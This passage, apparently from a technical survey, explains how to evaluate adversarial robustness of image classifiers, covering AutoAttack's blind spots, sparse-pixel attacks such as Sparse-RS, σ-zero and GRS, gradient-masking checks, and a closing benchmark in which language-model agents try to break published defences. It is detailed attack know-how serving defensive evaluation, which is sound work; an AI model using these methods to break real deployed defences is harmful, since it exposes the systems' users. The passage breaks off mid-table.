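For a rough answer, a tester can cut much more. When Croce and colleagues compared robustness across classes of pictures, they ran only APGD-T, with three target labels and 20 steps for each. The results differed from the full evaluation by less than half a point on average. That error is acceptable while developing a defence, but it is larger than many gaps between neighbours on a leaderboard.

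Ye Liu and co-workers tried to improve the search itself with Adaptive Auto Attack, which stops working on pictures that seem hard to attack. They report that it gave a lower robust accuracy than earlier methods on all of the nearly 50 defences they tested, with a tenth of the iterations on average. The method also won a 2021 competition with 1,681 teams.

A picture counts as robust if the attack gives up on it, so giving up can only make the attack weaker. If the reported gains are right, they must come from using the saved steps better on other pictures. The claimed saving is in iterations, though, so a tester should compare query counts before relying on it.

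A different tool, with a name similar to AutoAttack's, automatically builds a new attack for each defence. It found between 3.0% and 50.8% more adversarial examples than AutoAttack on 10 of 24 defences, and was about as strong or stronger on the rest. Because it partly automates the design of adaptive attacks, it is better suited, as they are, to checking a single defence than to ranking many.

### Where AutoAttack still overstates robustness

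*Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) is too optimistic in arguing that masked gradients are unlikely to inflate an AutoAttack result because Square Attack does not use gradients. On the defence that fell from 18.50% to 7.40% when Square Attack had 30 restarts, the standard run revealed that the gradients were misleading but was too short to show how weak the network was.

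AutoAttack can also fail because it aims at the wrong target. *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (2026) describes this problem in defences that add dummy labels to a network. For example, a classifier might have the labels "beach" and "harbour" and a dummy label for each. If the network returns "dummy beach", the defence converts it to "beach".

Suppose the logits for the beach picture are 2.4 for "beach", 2.2 for "dummy beach" and 1.6 for "harbour". The easiest way to change the network's raw label is to raise the "dummy beach" logit slightly. AutoAttack does this, records a success and stops attacking the picture, but the defence still returns "beach". To fool the whole system, an attack would have to raise the logit for "harbour" or its dummy above those of both beach labels. *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack* concludes that AutoAttack severely overestimates the robustness of such defences.

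The problem comes partly from the scores the tester passes to AutoAttack. Combining each label's score with its dummy's score first should at least give AutoAttack the right goal, although the combined scores might be harder to attack with gradients.

Random outputs cause a similar error. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *AutoAttackFix* that AutoAttack decides whether a picture is adversarial from a single evaluation. If a random defence mislabels a changed picture 10% of the time, it will almost certainly mislabel it at least once in 100 independent evaluations. AutoAttack then stores that picture as a success and stops searching, but the defence will label it correctly 90% of the time when the tester evaluates it again.

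Croce and Hein had partly dealt with this in their tests of random defences. They evaluated the candidates from each attack five times and kept the one that the network misclassified most often. Liu and colleagues changed AutoAttack's selection rule to account for the randomness. They did this while studying defences that use a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to clean up each picture before classifying it.

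A tester can detect both errors by running the images AutoAttack saved through the complete defence again, several times if the defence's outputs are random. If accuracy on these images is higher than the robust accuracy AutoAttack recorded during the run, the attack stopped too early, and neither figure is a good estimate of robustness.

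## Running the test for sparse changes

AutoAttack's gradient attacks move many colour values a little at a time. They don't suit a test that limits the number of changed pixels but lets each one take any colour, because the attacker then has to choose which pixels to change as well as their new colours. Most recent tests of this kind allow 20 changed pixels on CIFAR-10 and between 20 and 200 on ImageNet.

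### Why the search is hard

A CIFAR-10 image has 1,024 pixels, so there are about 5.5 × 10⁴¹ ways to pick 20 of them. Even if each changed pixel is limited to the eight extreme colours, where red, green and blue are each 0 or 1, there are about 10¹⁸ ways to colour each set of 20 pixels.

The number of options would not matter if the attacker could rank the pixels reliably. Ranking them is easy in the toy classifier because the margin is a weighted sum. With the best colours, the first pixel can lower the margin by 1.6, the second by 4.3 and the third by 3.5, so an attacker who may change only one pixel picks the second.

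In a deep network, an attacker would have to estimate these numbers from the gradient, which describes the effect of small changes, but recolouring a pixel is a large change. Suppose that raising one colour value by v changes the margin by −2v + 3v². The slope at v = 0 is −2. For a step of 8/255, this slope predicts that the margin will fall by 0.063, close to the actual fall of 0.060. For a step of 1, it predicts a fall of 2, but the margin rises by 1.

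*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) proves a general bound on this error. If each pixel has C colour channels, and λ is the fastest rate at which the gradient can change as one pixel's colour changes, then the prediction for that pixel is off by at most λC/2. In the example, C is 1 and λ is 6, so the bound is 3, which equals the error at v = 1. The error shrinks with the square of the step's length, so it matters much less for the small steps of a dense attack.

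The same problem appears in real networks. On an ImageNet network trained for robustness, the gradient predicted that the most promising 0.1% of unchanged pixels would each lower the margin by 0.074 on average, but changing them raised it by 0.020.

The pixel limit also makes it hard to move gradually from one solution to another. Under an ℓ2 or ℓ∞ limit, the average of two allowed changes is also allowed. But if one change recolours pixels 1 to 20 and another recolours pixels 21 to 40, their average recolours 40 pixels and exceeds the limit.

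### PGD-ℓ0 and Sparse-RS

PGD-ℓ0, which Croce and Hein introduced in 2019, takes a gradient step on the whole picture, keeps the k pixels with the largest changes and restores the rest to their original values. This makes it hard for new pixels to enter the set. For example, if the limit is one pixel, the chosen pixel has already moved by 0.8 and a step moves each pixel by at most 0.1, no other pixel can replace it at the next step, even if changing that other pixel would be more useful. Longer steps would let new pixels in, but the gradient is a poor predictor of their effect. In *Sparse-PGD*, Zhong and Liu (2024) describe PGD-ℓ0 as very likely to get trapped in local maxima, where no small step helps even though a better set of pixels exists.

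Sparse-RS avoids gradients altogether. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2022), in *Sparse-RS*, use a random search:

1. Pick k pixels at random and give each a random extreme colour.
2. Restore some of these pixels and recolour the same number of others, again at random.
3. Run the network on the new picture. Keep the swap if the loss has fallen, and undo it if not.
4. Repeat the last two steps, swapping fewer pixels at a time as the search goes on.

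The loss here is normally the margin, so lower is better for the attacker. Each attempt takes one forward pass.

*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* calculates how much it helps to keep only improvements. Suppose an attack changes 20 of a picture's 1,024 pixels, 50 of the 1,024 are helpful to the attacker, and the label flips once 10 of those 20 are helpful. An attack that learns nothing from the gradient and accepts every new set of pixels would succeed at most once in about 70 million steps. An attack that swaps one random pixel at a time and keeps only improvements needs about 300 steps, because it has to find ten improvements and each takes between 20 and 45 attempts on average.

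In 2022, Sparse-RS beat every white-box attack that Croce and colleagues compared it with. On an ordinary ImageNet ResNet-50, with at most 50 pixels changed, it reduced robust accuracy to 4.2%, compared with 18.8% for PGD-ℓ0. On another ordinary network, with at most 150 pixels changed, it fooled the network on every image, using a median of 25 queries.

Robust networks take much longer to attack. Zhong and Liu found that Sparse-RS was still improving after 10,000 queries. They also got better results by tuning its settings, so it does not fully meet the requirement that a standard attack work without tuning.

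### σ-zero

The ℓ0 norm is hard to minimise with gradients because a value counts as 1 as soon as it changes at all, and still counts as 1 however much further it moves. Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2024), in *σ-zero*, replace it with a smooth approximation:

ℓ̂₀(δ) = Σ δᵢ² / (δᵢ² + σ), with σ = 0.001

A colour value that changes by a large amount adds almost 1 to this sum, and one that barely changes adds almost nothing:

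| Change in one colour value | Amount added |
|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 0.01 | 0.09 |
| 0.03 | 0.47 |
| 0.1 | 0.91 |
| 0.5 | 0.996 |

The σ-zero attack minimises the margin plus this sum divided by the number of colour values in the picture. While the network still gives the right label, the attack mainly lowers the margin. Once the label flips, the margin term is fixed at zero, so the attack only makes the change sparser. If the right label returns, it goes back to lowering the margin. The attack therefore doesn't need to search for a good weight between the two terms, a step that makes Carlini and Wagner's attack slow.

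The smooth formula also barely counts very small changes. A change of 0.20 in one colour value and 0.001 in eight others has an ℓ0 norm of 9, but the formula gives 0.98. Cinà and colleagues found that an attack using the formula alone changed every colour value slightly. σ-zero therefore sets all changes smaller than a threshold to zero after each step. The threshold starts at 0.3, rises while the picture is adversarial and falls while it is not.

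In a comparison with PGD-ℓ0, Sparse-RS and Zhong and Liu's sparse-PGD, σ-zero had the highest success rate in 17 of 18 cases. Each attack could change only a limited number of colour values and use at most 2,000 queries per image. On one robust ImageNet network, with a limit of 100 colour values, σ-zero succeeded on 78.8% of images, compared with 66.3% for sparse-PGD and 45.9% for Sparse-RS.

*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* reports the opposite order, using a limit of 20 pixels and 10,000 steps or queries. On nine robust CIFAR-10 networks, σ-zero left robust accuracies of 19% to 37%, while Sparse-RS left 6% to 18%. Much of the reversal probably arises because the limit counts pixels rather than colour values. σ-zero minimises the number of changed colour values, so it may change one value in each of 24 pixels. This breaks the 20-pixel limit, even if recolouring 15 whole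 pixels would also have fooled the network. Sparse-RS also had five times as many queries as in the earlier comparison. The published version of σ-zero is therefore a good choice for limits on colour values but a poor one for limits on pixels.

### Sparse-PGD and sparse-AutoAttack

Sparse-PGD separates the choice of colours from the choice of pixels. It stores a possible colour change for every pixel and a mask that is 1 for the k pixels to be changed and 0 for the rest, then multiplies the two to get the perturbation.

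The attack updates the colours with the same sign step as ordinary PGD, limiting them only to the valid range. A gradient step would turn the mask's zeros and ones into fractions, so the attack instead keeps a continuous score for each pixel, updates the scores with the gradient, and selects the k pixels with the highest scores.

For example, if the toy picture's three pixels have scores of 0.2, 0.9 and 0.8 and the limit is one pixel, the attack changes the second pixel. If a gradient step moves the scores to 0.2, 0.85 and 0.88, the attack switches to the third. A smaller step might leave the order, and therefore the mask, unchanged. If the mask stays the same for three steps in a row without success, the attack draws new random scores.

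Zhong and Liu use two versions of the attack. The projected version updates the colours of only the selected pixels, which refines the current solution. The unprojected version updates the colours of all pixels, so a pixel that enters the set later already has a promising colour. Neither version is better on every network.

Both versions rely on the gradient to estimate the effect of giving a pixel its full colour change, and this estimate can be badly wrong. They also accept every step, even one that makes the picture less adversarial.

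Sparse-AutoAttack runs the unprojected version of Sparse-PGD, then the projected version, then Sparse-RS, for 10,000 iterations each. It drops an image once an attack makes the model misclassify it. Zhong and Liu left out AutoAttack's momentum, shrinking step sizes and DLR loss because these did not help under a pixel limit. They also left out targeted attacks, which were weaker for the same amount of computation.

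The sparse-AutoAttack paper describes the attack as similar to AutoAttack in computational complexity. But an image that survives takes 50,000 queries, about five times as many as in AutoAttack.

These are some of their results on CIFAR-10 with a limit of 20 pixels. The sparse-PGD column gives the lower of the two versions' robust accuracies.

| Network | PGD-ℓ0 | Sparse-PGD | Sparse-RS | Sparse-AutoAttack |
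|---|---|---|---|---|
| No robustness training | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Trained against ℓ∞ changes | 21.4% | 9.1% | 8.5% | 6.7% |
| Trained against ℓ2 changes | 17.2% | 5.8% | 10.5% | 4.9% |
| Trained against ℓ1 changes | 39.8% | 17.9% | 25.0% | 16.9% |
| Trained against PGD-ℓ0 | 61.1% | 27.3% | 4.9% | 4.5% |
| Trained against sparse-PGD (sAT) | 78.0% | 75.3% | 36.2% | 36.2% |
| Trained against sparse-PGD (sTRADES) | 86.1% | 81.7% | 61.8% | 61.7% |

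### Why one sparse attack is not enough

Zhong and Liu trained the last two networks in the table, sAT and sTRADES, on adversarial examples from 20 steps of sparse-PGD. For sTRADES, they also used a loss that balances accuracy on clean pictures against stability under attack. Running only sparse-PGD on the sAT network would overstate its robust accuracy by 39 percentage points. Running only Sparse-RS would avoid that error, but it would overstate the robust accuracy of the ℓ1-trained network by 8 points.

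*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* reports almost the same results for these two networks on 2,000 test pictures. The two versions of sparse-PGD left 75% to 84% of pictures unbroken, while Sparse-RS left 35% to 61%. On both networks, the gradient tended to rank pixels in the wrong order. The rank correlation between the predicted and true effects of changing a pixel was −0.24 for sAT and −0.17 for sTRADES. Training against sparse-PGD seems to have produced gradients that lead sparse-PGD to the wrong pixels.

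The effect is even stronger when the training attack is weaker. Zhong, Huang and Liu (2025), in *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing*, trained a network on a one-step version of sparse-PGD. The network classified 77.5% of clean pictures correctly and 90.4% of pictures changed by the one-step attack, but sparse-AutoAttack reduced its accuracy to zero. Scaling down the one-step changes without moving them to other pixels reduced accuracy to 69.1% at the lowest, so the one-step attack had failed mainly because it chose the wrong pixels.

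Even sparse-AutoAttack can miss most of the adversarial examples on such networks, as Zhong and Liu's own results with patches show. They adapted their attacks to change small square blocks of pixels instead of scattered ones. Two blocks of 3 × 3 pixels cover at most 18 pixels, so any such change also obeys a 20-pixel limit. An attack restricted to these blocks has fewer options, and a perfect search could never do better with them than with 20 pixels of its choice. On networks trained against sparse-PGD, however, the restricted attack did much better:

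| Network | Scattered pixels | Robust accuracy | Blocks | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 20 | 0.0% | two of 3 × 3 | 1.7% |
| CIFAR-10, sTRADES | 20 | 61.7% | two of 3 × 3 | 46.7% |
| ImageNet-100, ordinary | 200 | 0.0% | two of 10 × 10 | 4.0% |
| ImageNet-100, sAT | 200 | 61.2% | two of 10 × 10 | 10.0% |

On ImageNet-100, a version of ImageNet with 100 classes, the standard sparse test gave the sAT network a robust accuracy of 61.2% under a 200-pixel limit. The true figure is at most 10.0%, because the block changes stay within that limit and reduce accuracy to 10.0%. Zhong and Liu present the block results as evidence that training against one type of change does not protect a network against another. The results are also evidence that the search over scattered pixels failed. A plausible reason is that neighbouring pixels reinforce each other, and a search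 that picks pixels one by one rarely puts many of them side by side.

A tester can guard against this by adding a block attack to the sparse test. The projected version of sparse-PGD produced nearly all the successful attacks in the block tests, leaving accuracy at 46.9% on the sTRADES network and 10.6% on the sAT network, so adding this one run would have exposed the problem.

### Letting the gradient propose and the loss decide

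Gradient-guided Random Search (GRS), the attack introduced in *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss*, tries to replace sparse-AutoAttack with a single run. It swaps pixels and keeps only improvements, as Sparse-RS does, but uses the gradient to suggest the swaps. Each step has five parts:

1. For every unchanged pixel, use the gradient to find the most promising extreme colour and predict how far it would lower the margin.
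2. For every changed pixel, predict how much its current change contributes.
3. Draw some pixels to add, favouring those with high predictions, and the same number to remove, favouring those that contribute little.
4. Give the added pixels their most promising colours and run the network on the result.
5. Keep the swap only if the margin has fallen. Until a swap succeeds, do not propose the same pixels again unless the supply of untried ones runs out.

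The toy classifier shows what the gradient adds. On the version of the beach picture with a margin of 3, an attack allowed to change one pixel might start with the first, which can never flip the label by itself. Sparse-RS would swap it for the second or third pixel in one of eight extreme colours, and only 3 of these 16 swaps flip the label. GRS would swap it for the second pixel in pure red or the third with full green and blue and no red, and either swap flips the label.

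In a deep network the predictions are less reliable, so GRS follows them loosely. It draws pixels to add with probability proportional to exp(z/4), where z is the number of standard deviations by which a pixel's prediction exceeds the average. A pixel with z = 4 is only 2.7 times as likely to be drawn as an average one. For removals, GRS uses exp(z), so a pixel with z = 4 is 55 times as likely to be drawn.

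The rank correlation between predicted and true effects, measured on four robust ImageNet networks, was only 0.06 to 0.12 for adding a pixel but 0.63 to 0.65 for removing one.

### How GRS compares with sparse-AutoAttack

The main tests used 12 CIFAR-10 networks, one of them at two limits, and five ImageNet networks with a limit of 50 pixels, for 18 settings in total. Every attack had 10,000 steps or queries. On 17 of the 18 settings, GRS did at least as well as the best single attack in sparse-AutoAttack, and its robust accuracy was lower than the full ensemble's or at most one point higher. On eight settings, it was significantly stronger than the ensemble in a paired test on the images that only one of the two broke.

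These are six of the results, again with the better version of sparse-PGD:

| Network and pixel limit | Sparse-PGD | Sparse-RS | Sparse-AutoAttack | GRS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, trained against ℓ∞ (20) | 9.4% | 7.2% | 6.3% | 4.6% |
| CIFAR-10, trained against ℓ2 (20) | 5.8% | 10.9% | 4.7% | 6.4% |
| CIFAR-10, sAT (20) | 75.0% | 35.2% | 35.2% | 34.8% |
| CIFAR-10, sTRADES (20) | 80.5% | 61.4% | 61.3% | 58.0% |
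| ImageNet, ordinary ResNet-50 (50) | 3.7% | 5.3% | 2.6% | 3.3% |
| ImageNet, robust XCiT-S12 (50) | 30.5% | 40.3% | 28.4% | 26.4% |

GRS was significantly weaker in only one main setting, the ℓ2-trained network in the second row. It was also weaker on the ordinary ResNet-50 when the limit rose to 100 pixels (0.9% against 0.3%), and with one of three random seeds at 50 pixels.

GRS needs less computation than sparse-AutoAttack. It uses the equivalent of 30,000 forward passes per image, while sparse-AutoAttack uses up to 70,000. On one graphics processor, GRS took 138 to 166 seconds per 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, and the three attacks in sparse-AutoAttack took 527 to 699 seconds in total.

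The timings make GRS look somewhat better than it is. They assume that every attack in the ensemble runs on every image, but the real sparse-AutoAttack skips images it has already broken. Sparse-RS should also take a third as long as sparse-PGD, based on the number of passes, but its official code took 1.6 to 3.1 times as long as sparse-PGD. The reduction in computation, from 7 units to 3, better reflects the algorithm's own contribution.

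The timings also come only from networks on which the attacks succeed on more than 90% of images and can stop early. On the sTRADES network, where the attack fails on most images, Zhong and Liu needed 148 minutes to run sparse-AutoAttack on 1,000 images, using an older processor.

An earlier version of GRS used 6.9 units of computation per image, nearly the same as sparse-AutoAttack. It was significantly stronger than sparse-AutoAttack on 8 of the 13 CIFAR-10 configurations and significantly weaker on one. Splitting the computation between two shorter runs with different random seeds gave a lower robust accuracy than one long run on 9 of the 13 configurations.

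### What makes GRS work, and how far to trust it

To find out which parts of GRS matter, its designers removed them one at a time. Accepting every swap, instead of only improvements, had by far the largest effect. It raised robust accuracy by 11.5 to 29.2 points on five CIFAR-10 configurations and by 9.1 to 24.0 points on the ImageNet networks. The other changes mattered much less:

| Change to the attack on CIFAR-10 | Increase in robust accuracy (points) |
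|---|---|
| Accept every swap | 11.5 to 29.2 |
| Use random extreme colours | 0.9 to 2.5 |
| Choose pixels uniformly at random | 0.5 to 1.3 |

The last two rows come from tests on the earlier version of GRS, which performs about equally well on CIFAR-10.

*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* takes this as support for its view that sparse-PGD fails because it accepts every step, not because of the gradient itself. The evidence for that view is weaker than it looks. On the ℓ∞-trained network in the first row of the results, GRS left 26.1% when it accepted every swap, but sparse-PGD, which also accepts every step, left only 9.4%. The experiment shows that GRS depends on rejecting bad swaps, but not how much sparse-PGD would gain from doing the same.

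The designers also cannot fully explain why GRS beat Sparse-RS by 3.4 points on the sTRADES network. None of their measurements of single swaps suggested that the gradient would help there.

GRS is a new preprint, and its designers ran all the comparisons themselves. They promise to release the code and the result for each image, which would let others check the findings. They chose the settings on different images from those used in the final tests, but three of the settings came from a comparison of nine variants on two of the ImageNet networks. Without these three settings, GRS ended 1.4 to 2.4 points above sparse-AutoAttack on four of the five ImageNet networks. The settings also helped on networks that were not used to choose them, which makes overfitting less likely.

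Some of the rival attacks may have had poor settings. On an ordinary ImageNet ResNet-50 with a limit of 50 pixels, PGD-ℓ0 left 48.2% of images correctly classified in the GRS tests, but only 18.8% in the tests by Croce and colleagues. Sparse-RS left 5.3% and 4.2%, a much smaller difference. The two tests used different images and perhaps different trained weights, but those differences would probably have affected both attacks. Poor settings for PGD-ℓ0 would not weaken the comparison with sparse-AutoAttack, which does not include it.

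For now, sparse-AutoAttack with an added block attack is the safer choice for a published result. Once the code for GRS is available, GRS will be worth running as well, because each attack succeeds on some images where the other fails. On the XCiT-S12 network, 28.4% of images were still classified correctly after sparse-AutoAttack and 26.4% after GRS, but only 23.4% withstood both attacks.

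## Telling a robust model from a failed attack

Testers cannot tell from robust accuracy alone whether a network is robust or the attack failed. Sparse-PGD, for example, failed on the networks trained against it. Testers therefore also have to look at how the attack behaved, and most methods for doing this came from two re-examinations of published defences.

### Twenty-two defences re-examined

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018 whose designers claimed white-box robustness without a certificate. Seven relied on gradient masking, and Athalye and colleagues broke six of these completely and one partly. The other two, including the method of Mądry and colleagues, trained the network on adversarial examples, and Athalye and colleagues could not refute the claims made for them.

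They found three ways in which the defences had masked their gradients, and a way around each:

- Some defences contain a step with no useful slope. Rounding each colour value to the nearest tenth, for example, has a slope of zero almost everywhere. The attacker runs the real step in the forward pass but treats it in the backward pass as if it left the picture unchanged.
- Some defences alter the picture or the network at random, so each gradient reflects only one random draw. The attacker averages the gradient over many draws.
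- Some defences run a network many times in a row to clean up the picture, which can make the gradient shrink to nothing or grow out of control. The attacker searches over different variables, chosen so that the gradient does not have to pass through the loop.

Two years later, Tramèr and colleagues broke the thirteen newer defences they examined with existing techniques. They concluded that the designers had good tools but lacked a good method of evaluation.

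### How one defence hid its gradient

One of the thirteen, k-Winners-Take-All, was designed to mask its gradient. Each layer passes on only its k largest outputs and replaces the rest with zero. Suppose k is 2 and a layer's outputs are 0.90, 0.52, 0.51 and 0.10, so the layer passes on the first two. If a tiny change to the picture turns the middle outputs into 0.51 and 0.52, the layer drops the second output and passes on the third, and the next layer receives a very different input. Over many layers, these jumps break the loss into small pieces. The gradient gives the slope within the current piece but no information about the jump at its edge.

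On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the designers reported a robust accuracy of 13.1% for the defence alone and 50.0% when they also trained the network on adversarial examples. Their attacks ran for only 20 to 40 steps without restarts, and their black-box test used only examples transferred from another network.

Tramèr and colleagues noticed that some attacks in this evaluation minimised the ℓ2 norm, yet often did nearly as well under the ℓ∞ limit as attacks designed for it. They then ran PGD for 400 steps. The loss jumped up and down, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples by luck. The margin also jumped repeatedly when they plotted it along a random direction, even though they changed the input by at most 0.1%.

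To smooth out the jumps, they averaged the gradient over 20,000 random points around the picture before each step. After 100 steps, accuracy was 0% for the defence alone and 0.16% for the version trained on adversarial examples. The defence had therefore made that training less effective than it is on an ordinary network. The attack computed two million gradients per picture. Each gradient takes a forward and a backward pass, which makes four million queries, roughly 400 times as many as AutoAttack uses on a picture it fails to break. This attack needed far more than an ordinary amount of computing, although an ordinary amount was enough to reveal that something was wrong.

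### Four checks, in the order to run them

Carlini and colleagues turned such warning signs into a checklist. Four of the checks take little work, and we can try them on the toy classifier with its logits multiplied by 200, which PGD with the cross-entropy loss could not attack.

A tester should start by removing the perturbation limit. The attacker could then replace the picture with one from another class, so a working attack should succeed on 100% of pictures. On the toy picture, PGD still fails. Failure without a limit means the search is stuck, usually because the gradients are useless or the code has a bug. A very large limit also works as a test. At an ℓ∞ limit of 0.5, an attacker can turn every picture into the same plain grey. The network must then give every picture the same label, so accuracy should drop at least to the level of random guessing.

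The next check is to run the attack for more steps. An attack that keeps the best picture it has found cannot get weaker with more steps, so a drop in success suggests that the code throws away adversarial examples. If success rises noticeably when the number of steps doubles, the shorter attack had not converged. A one-step attack beating a multi-step one is also a bad sign, which Athalye and colleagues attribute to the longer search getting stuck at a local optimum. The toy classifier passes this check only because the picture is in the same place after 1,000 steps as after ten.

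The tester should then try a black-box attack. If it does better than the white-box attack, masked gradients are the likely cause. On the toy picture, 300 random coin-toss changes of 0.06 have about a 97% chance of including at least one that flips the label, while PGD started from the original picture never succeeds.

This comparison exposed the weakness of thermometer encoding, one of the nine defences from 2018. It replaces each colour value with a row of ones and zeros, so 0.66 becomes six ones followed by four zeros. In the designers' tests, a white-box attack reduced accuracy to 80%, while examples transferred from another network reduced it to 67%. Athalye and colleagues reduced it to 30% by using a smooth substitute for the encoding in the backward pass.

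Carlini and colleagues recommend making this comparison image by image, because an attack that is stronger on average can still fail on images where another succeeds. They also warn that random outputs can defeat black-box attacks, so a good result on a network with such outputs is weaker evidence of robustness. The threshold for a warning also matters. RobustBench warns at a gap of 0.2 percentage points, while *Auto-ART* (2026), which describes a framework that screens for masking before attacking, uses a threshold of 0.15. If that means 15 percentage points, the framework would have missed the 13-point gap in thermometer encoding.

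Finally, the tester should restart the attack from several random points. If the result changes a lot between restarts, the loss surface is probably rugged, the network's outputs are random, or each run is too short. On the toy picture, about one random start in ten has a margin small enough for the computer to store a nonzero gradient, and PGD can succeed from there. A single run would usually fail, but at least one of 20 restarts would succeed nearly 90% of the time.

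### Six indicators of a failed attack

In 2022, Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, turned checks of this kind into six measurements that a program can make automatically:

| Indicator | When it gives a warning | Suggested fix |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | The gradient is zero, or computing it causes an error | Replace the faulty step with a smooth one in the backward pass |
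| Unstable predictions | The loss differs by 10% or more, on average, at 100 random points very close to the picture | Average the gradient over random changes |
| Silent success | The attack found an adversarial example but returned a picture that is not one | Keep the best picture found |
| Incomplete optimisation | The last ten steps account for at least 1% of the total improvement in the loss | Take more or longer steps |
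| Transfer failure | The picture fools the simplified copy that the attack used, but not the full defence | Attack the full defence |
| Unconstrained attack failure | The attack fails even without a perturbation limit | Change the loss |

A tester computes the first two indicators on about ten pictures before running the attack, because a full run would be wasted if the gradients were useless. After the run, they check the next three indicators and repeat the attack where necessary. If the attack still fails and no indicator shows a problem, they run it on a small sample without a perturbation limit.

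Pintor and colleagues tried this on seven defences, with 100 pictures for each:

| Defence | Indicators that gave a warning | Original robust accuracy | After fixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | unavailable gradients, unconstrained failure | 95% | 1% |
| k-Winners-Take-All | unstable predictions, silent success, incomplete optimisation, unconstrained failure | 67% | 9% |
| Random input transformations | unstable predictions, silent success, incomplete optimisation | 32% | 0% |
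| Ensemble of diverse networks | incomplete optimisation, unconstrained failure | 48% | 0% |
| Detector from *Turning a Weakness into a Strength* | incomplete optimisation, unconstrained failure | 77% | 1% |
| JPEG compression | unavailable gradients, transfer failure | 74% | 1% |
| Deep neural rejection | incomplete optimisation, unconstrained failure | 75% | 3% |

They also tested an ordinary network, which had a robust accuracy of 0%, and one trained on adversarial examples, which had 48%. Neither produced any warnings, so an attack failing on many pictures is not enough to trigger the indicators.

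On k-Winners-Take-All, two indicators still gave warnings after the fixes. The warnings were probably correct, because Tramèr and colleagues had reduced robust accuracy to below 0.2% by averaging ten times as many gradients per step. The indicators also revealed faults in AutoAttack's components. On the detector in the fifth row, APGD left 68% robust accuracy with the DLR loss but only 3% with cross-entropy, although DLR is usually the stronger loss. The unconstrained test gave a warning for the DLR version.

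The results on six other networks are harder to interpret. Five came from RobustBench. When run without a perturbation limit, APGD failed on two to five of the ten pictures tested on each of these five networks, and on all ten for the sixth. Pintor and colleagues conclude that all six evaluations are unreliable, which seems too strong for the five RobustBench networks. A search that gets stuck far from the original picture can still work well within a limit of 8/255, and they did not produce an attack that lowered any of the six scores.

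### Planting an adversarial example

The indicators describe how a search went, but they cannot tell a tester whether there was anything to find. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, get around this by altering the network so that every tested picture has a known adversarial example. For each picture, the procedure is:

1. Make random altered copies of the picture, some well inside the perturbation limit and at least one exactly at the limit.
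2. Run the original picture and the copies through every layer of the network except the last.
3. Train a new last layer to give one label to the original and the inner copies, and another label to the copies at the limit. Skip the picture if the layer cannot separate them perfectly.
4. Attack the new network, starting from the original picture, with the same attack that the designers used on the defence.

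Each copy at the limit is an adversarial example for the new network, so an attack that finds none is too weak. The new network keeps most of the original, and Zimmermann and colleagues scale the new layer's outputs to match the range of the original logits. If oversized logits defeat an attack on the original network, they should also defeat it on the new one.

The test score is the share of pictures on which the attack succeeds, and an attack needs 95% to pass. Zimmermann and colleagues also measure how often random sampling succeeds when given about as many tries as the attack has queries. If random sampling does nearly as well as the attack, the test is too easy to be informative.

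They applied the test to the original evaluations of thirteen published defences, and eleven failed. Other researchers had already broken nine of these eleven. For one of the other two, the original attack scored only 4% on the test. Its code let some of the network's internal statistics change during the attack. With this fixed and 75 steps instead of 20, the attack scored 100%, and the defence's robust accuracy fell from 60.15% to at most 1%.

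The other newly broken defence used a detector, so it needs two versions of the test. In the regular version, the planted example must get past the detector. But the detector was not designed for the altered network and may reject almost nothing, so an attack that ignores it could still pass. The inverted version therefore plants an example that the detector rejects, and the attack must find a rejected example. The original attack scored 26% and 63% on the two versions. A new attack that took the detector into account scored 99% and lowered robust accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

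Two flawed evaluations passed the test. In one, the attack tried to move each picture away from the label the network had given it rather than from its true label, so it sometimes corrected the network's mistakes. The test did not detect this flaw because the altered network labels every original picture correctly. In the other, random sampling succeeded more than 75% of the time, and Zimmermann and colleagues could not make the test harder.

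A test can also be too hard, because the planted example may be more difficult to find than the real ones. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest starting with the hardest version and making it easier until the attack succeeds almost every time, then comparing the attack with random sampling. On one defence, robust accuracy was 32.32% under PGD, 8.16% under APGD and 0.71% under FAB. As the test got harder, PGD and APGD found fewer of the planted examples, while FAB still found all of them. The test can therefore distinguish a very good attack from one that is only good enough to break the defence.

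### What a clean result leaves open

An attack can pass all of these checks and still be far from the worst case. The planted examples come from random sampling, so finding them does not prove that an attack would find rarer or better hidden ones. Pintor and colleagues likewise warn that a stronger attack may exist even when none of their indicators is triggered. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) argues against treating five warning signs listed by Athalye and colleagues as a sufficient test for gradient masking. The signs do not cover every case, as Athalye and colleagues had cautioned.

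Carlini and colleagues call their own checklist "neither necessary nor sufficient", since some of the strongest defences do not meet every item on it and some useless ones may meet them all. Tramèr and colleagues found no clear warning signs in the published evaluation of one of the thirteen defences from 2020, partly because the evaluation contained few results. The defence's designers claimed that it detected 71.4% of attacks at 8/255, but the attack by Tramèr's team fooled the classifier every time, and the detector caught none of the changed pictures.

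Even when tests show no sign that an attack failed, the tester still has to design an attack against the particular defence, unless a certified lower bound is close to the measured robust accuracy.

### Automating adaptive attacks

Designing such an attack takes an expert's time, and Tramèr and colleagues argued in 2020 that nobody could automate it. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested how well language models could do it. They collected 51 implementations of published image defences and 24 simplified ones from a self-study course, and counted a defence as broken if the attack cut its accuracy to less than half its normal level.

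General-purpose coding agents broke none of the defences. A specialised agent that worked through the task in four stages broke 11 of the 51 published defences and 13 of the 24 simplified ones when it used Claude 3.7 Sonnet. With the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it broke more of the simplified defences (18) but fewer of the published ones (at most 9), so success on simplified defences did not reliably predict success on real research code.

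The four stages show where the agent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet got stuck:

| Stage | Published defences that reached it |
|---|---|
| Run the defence correctly | 31 of 51 |
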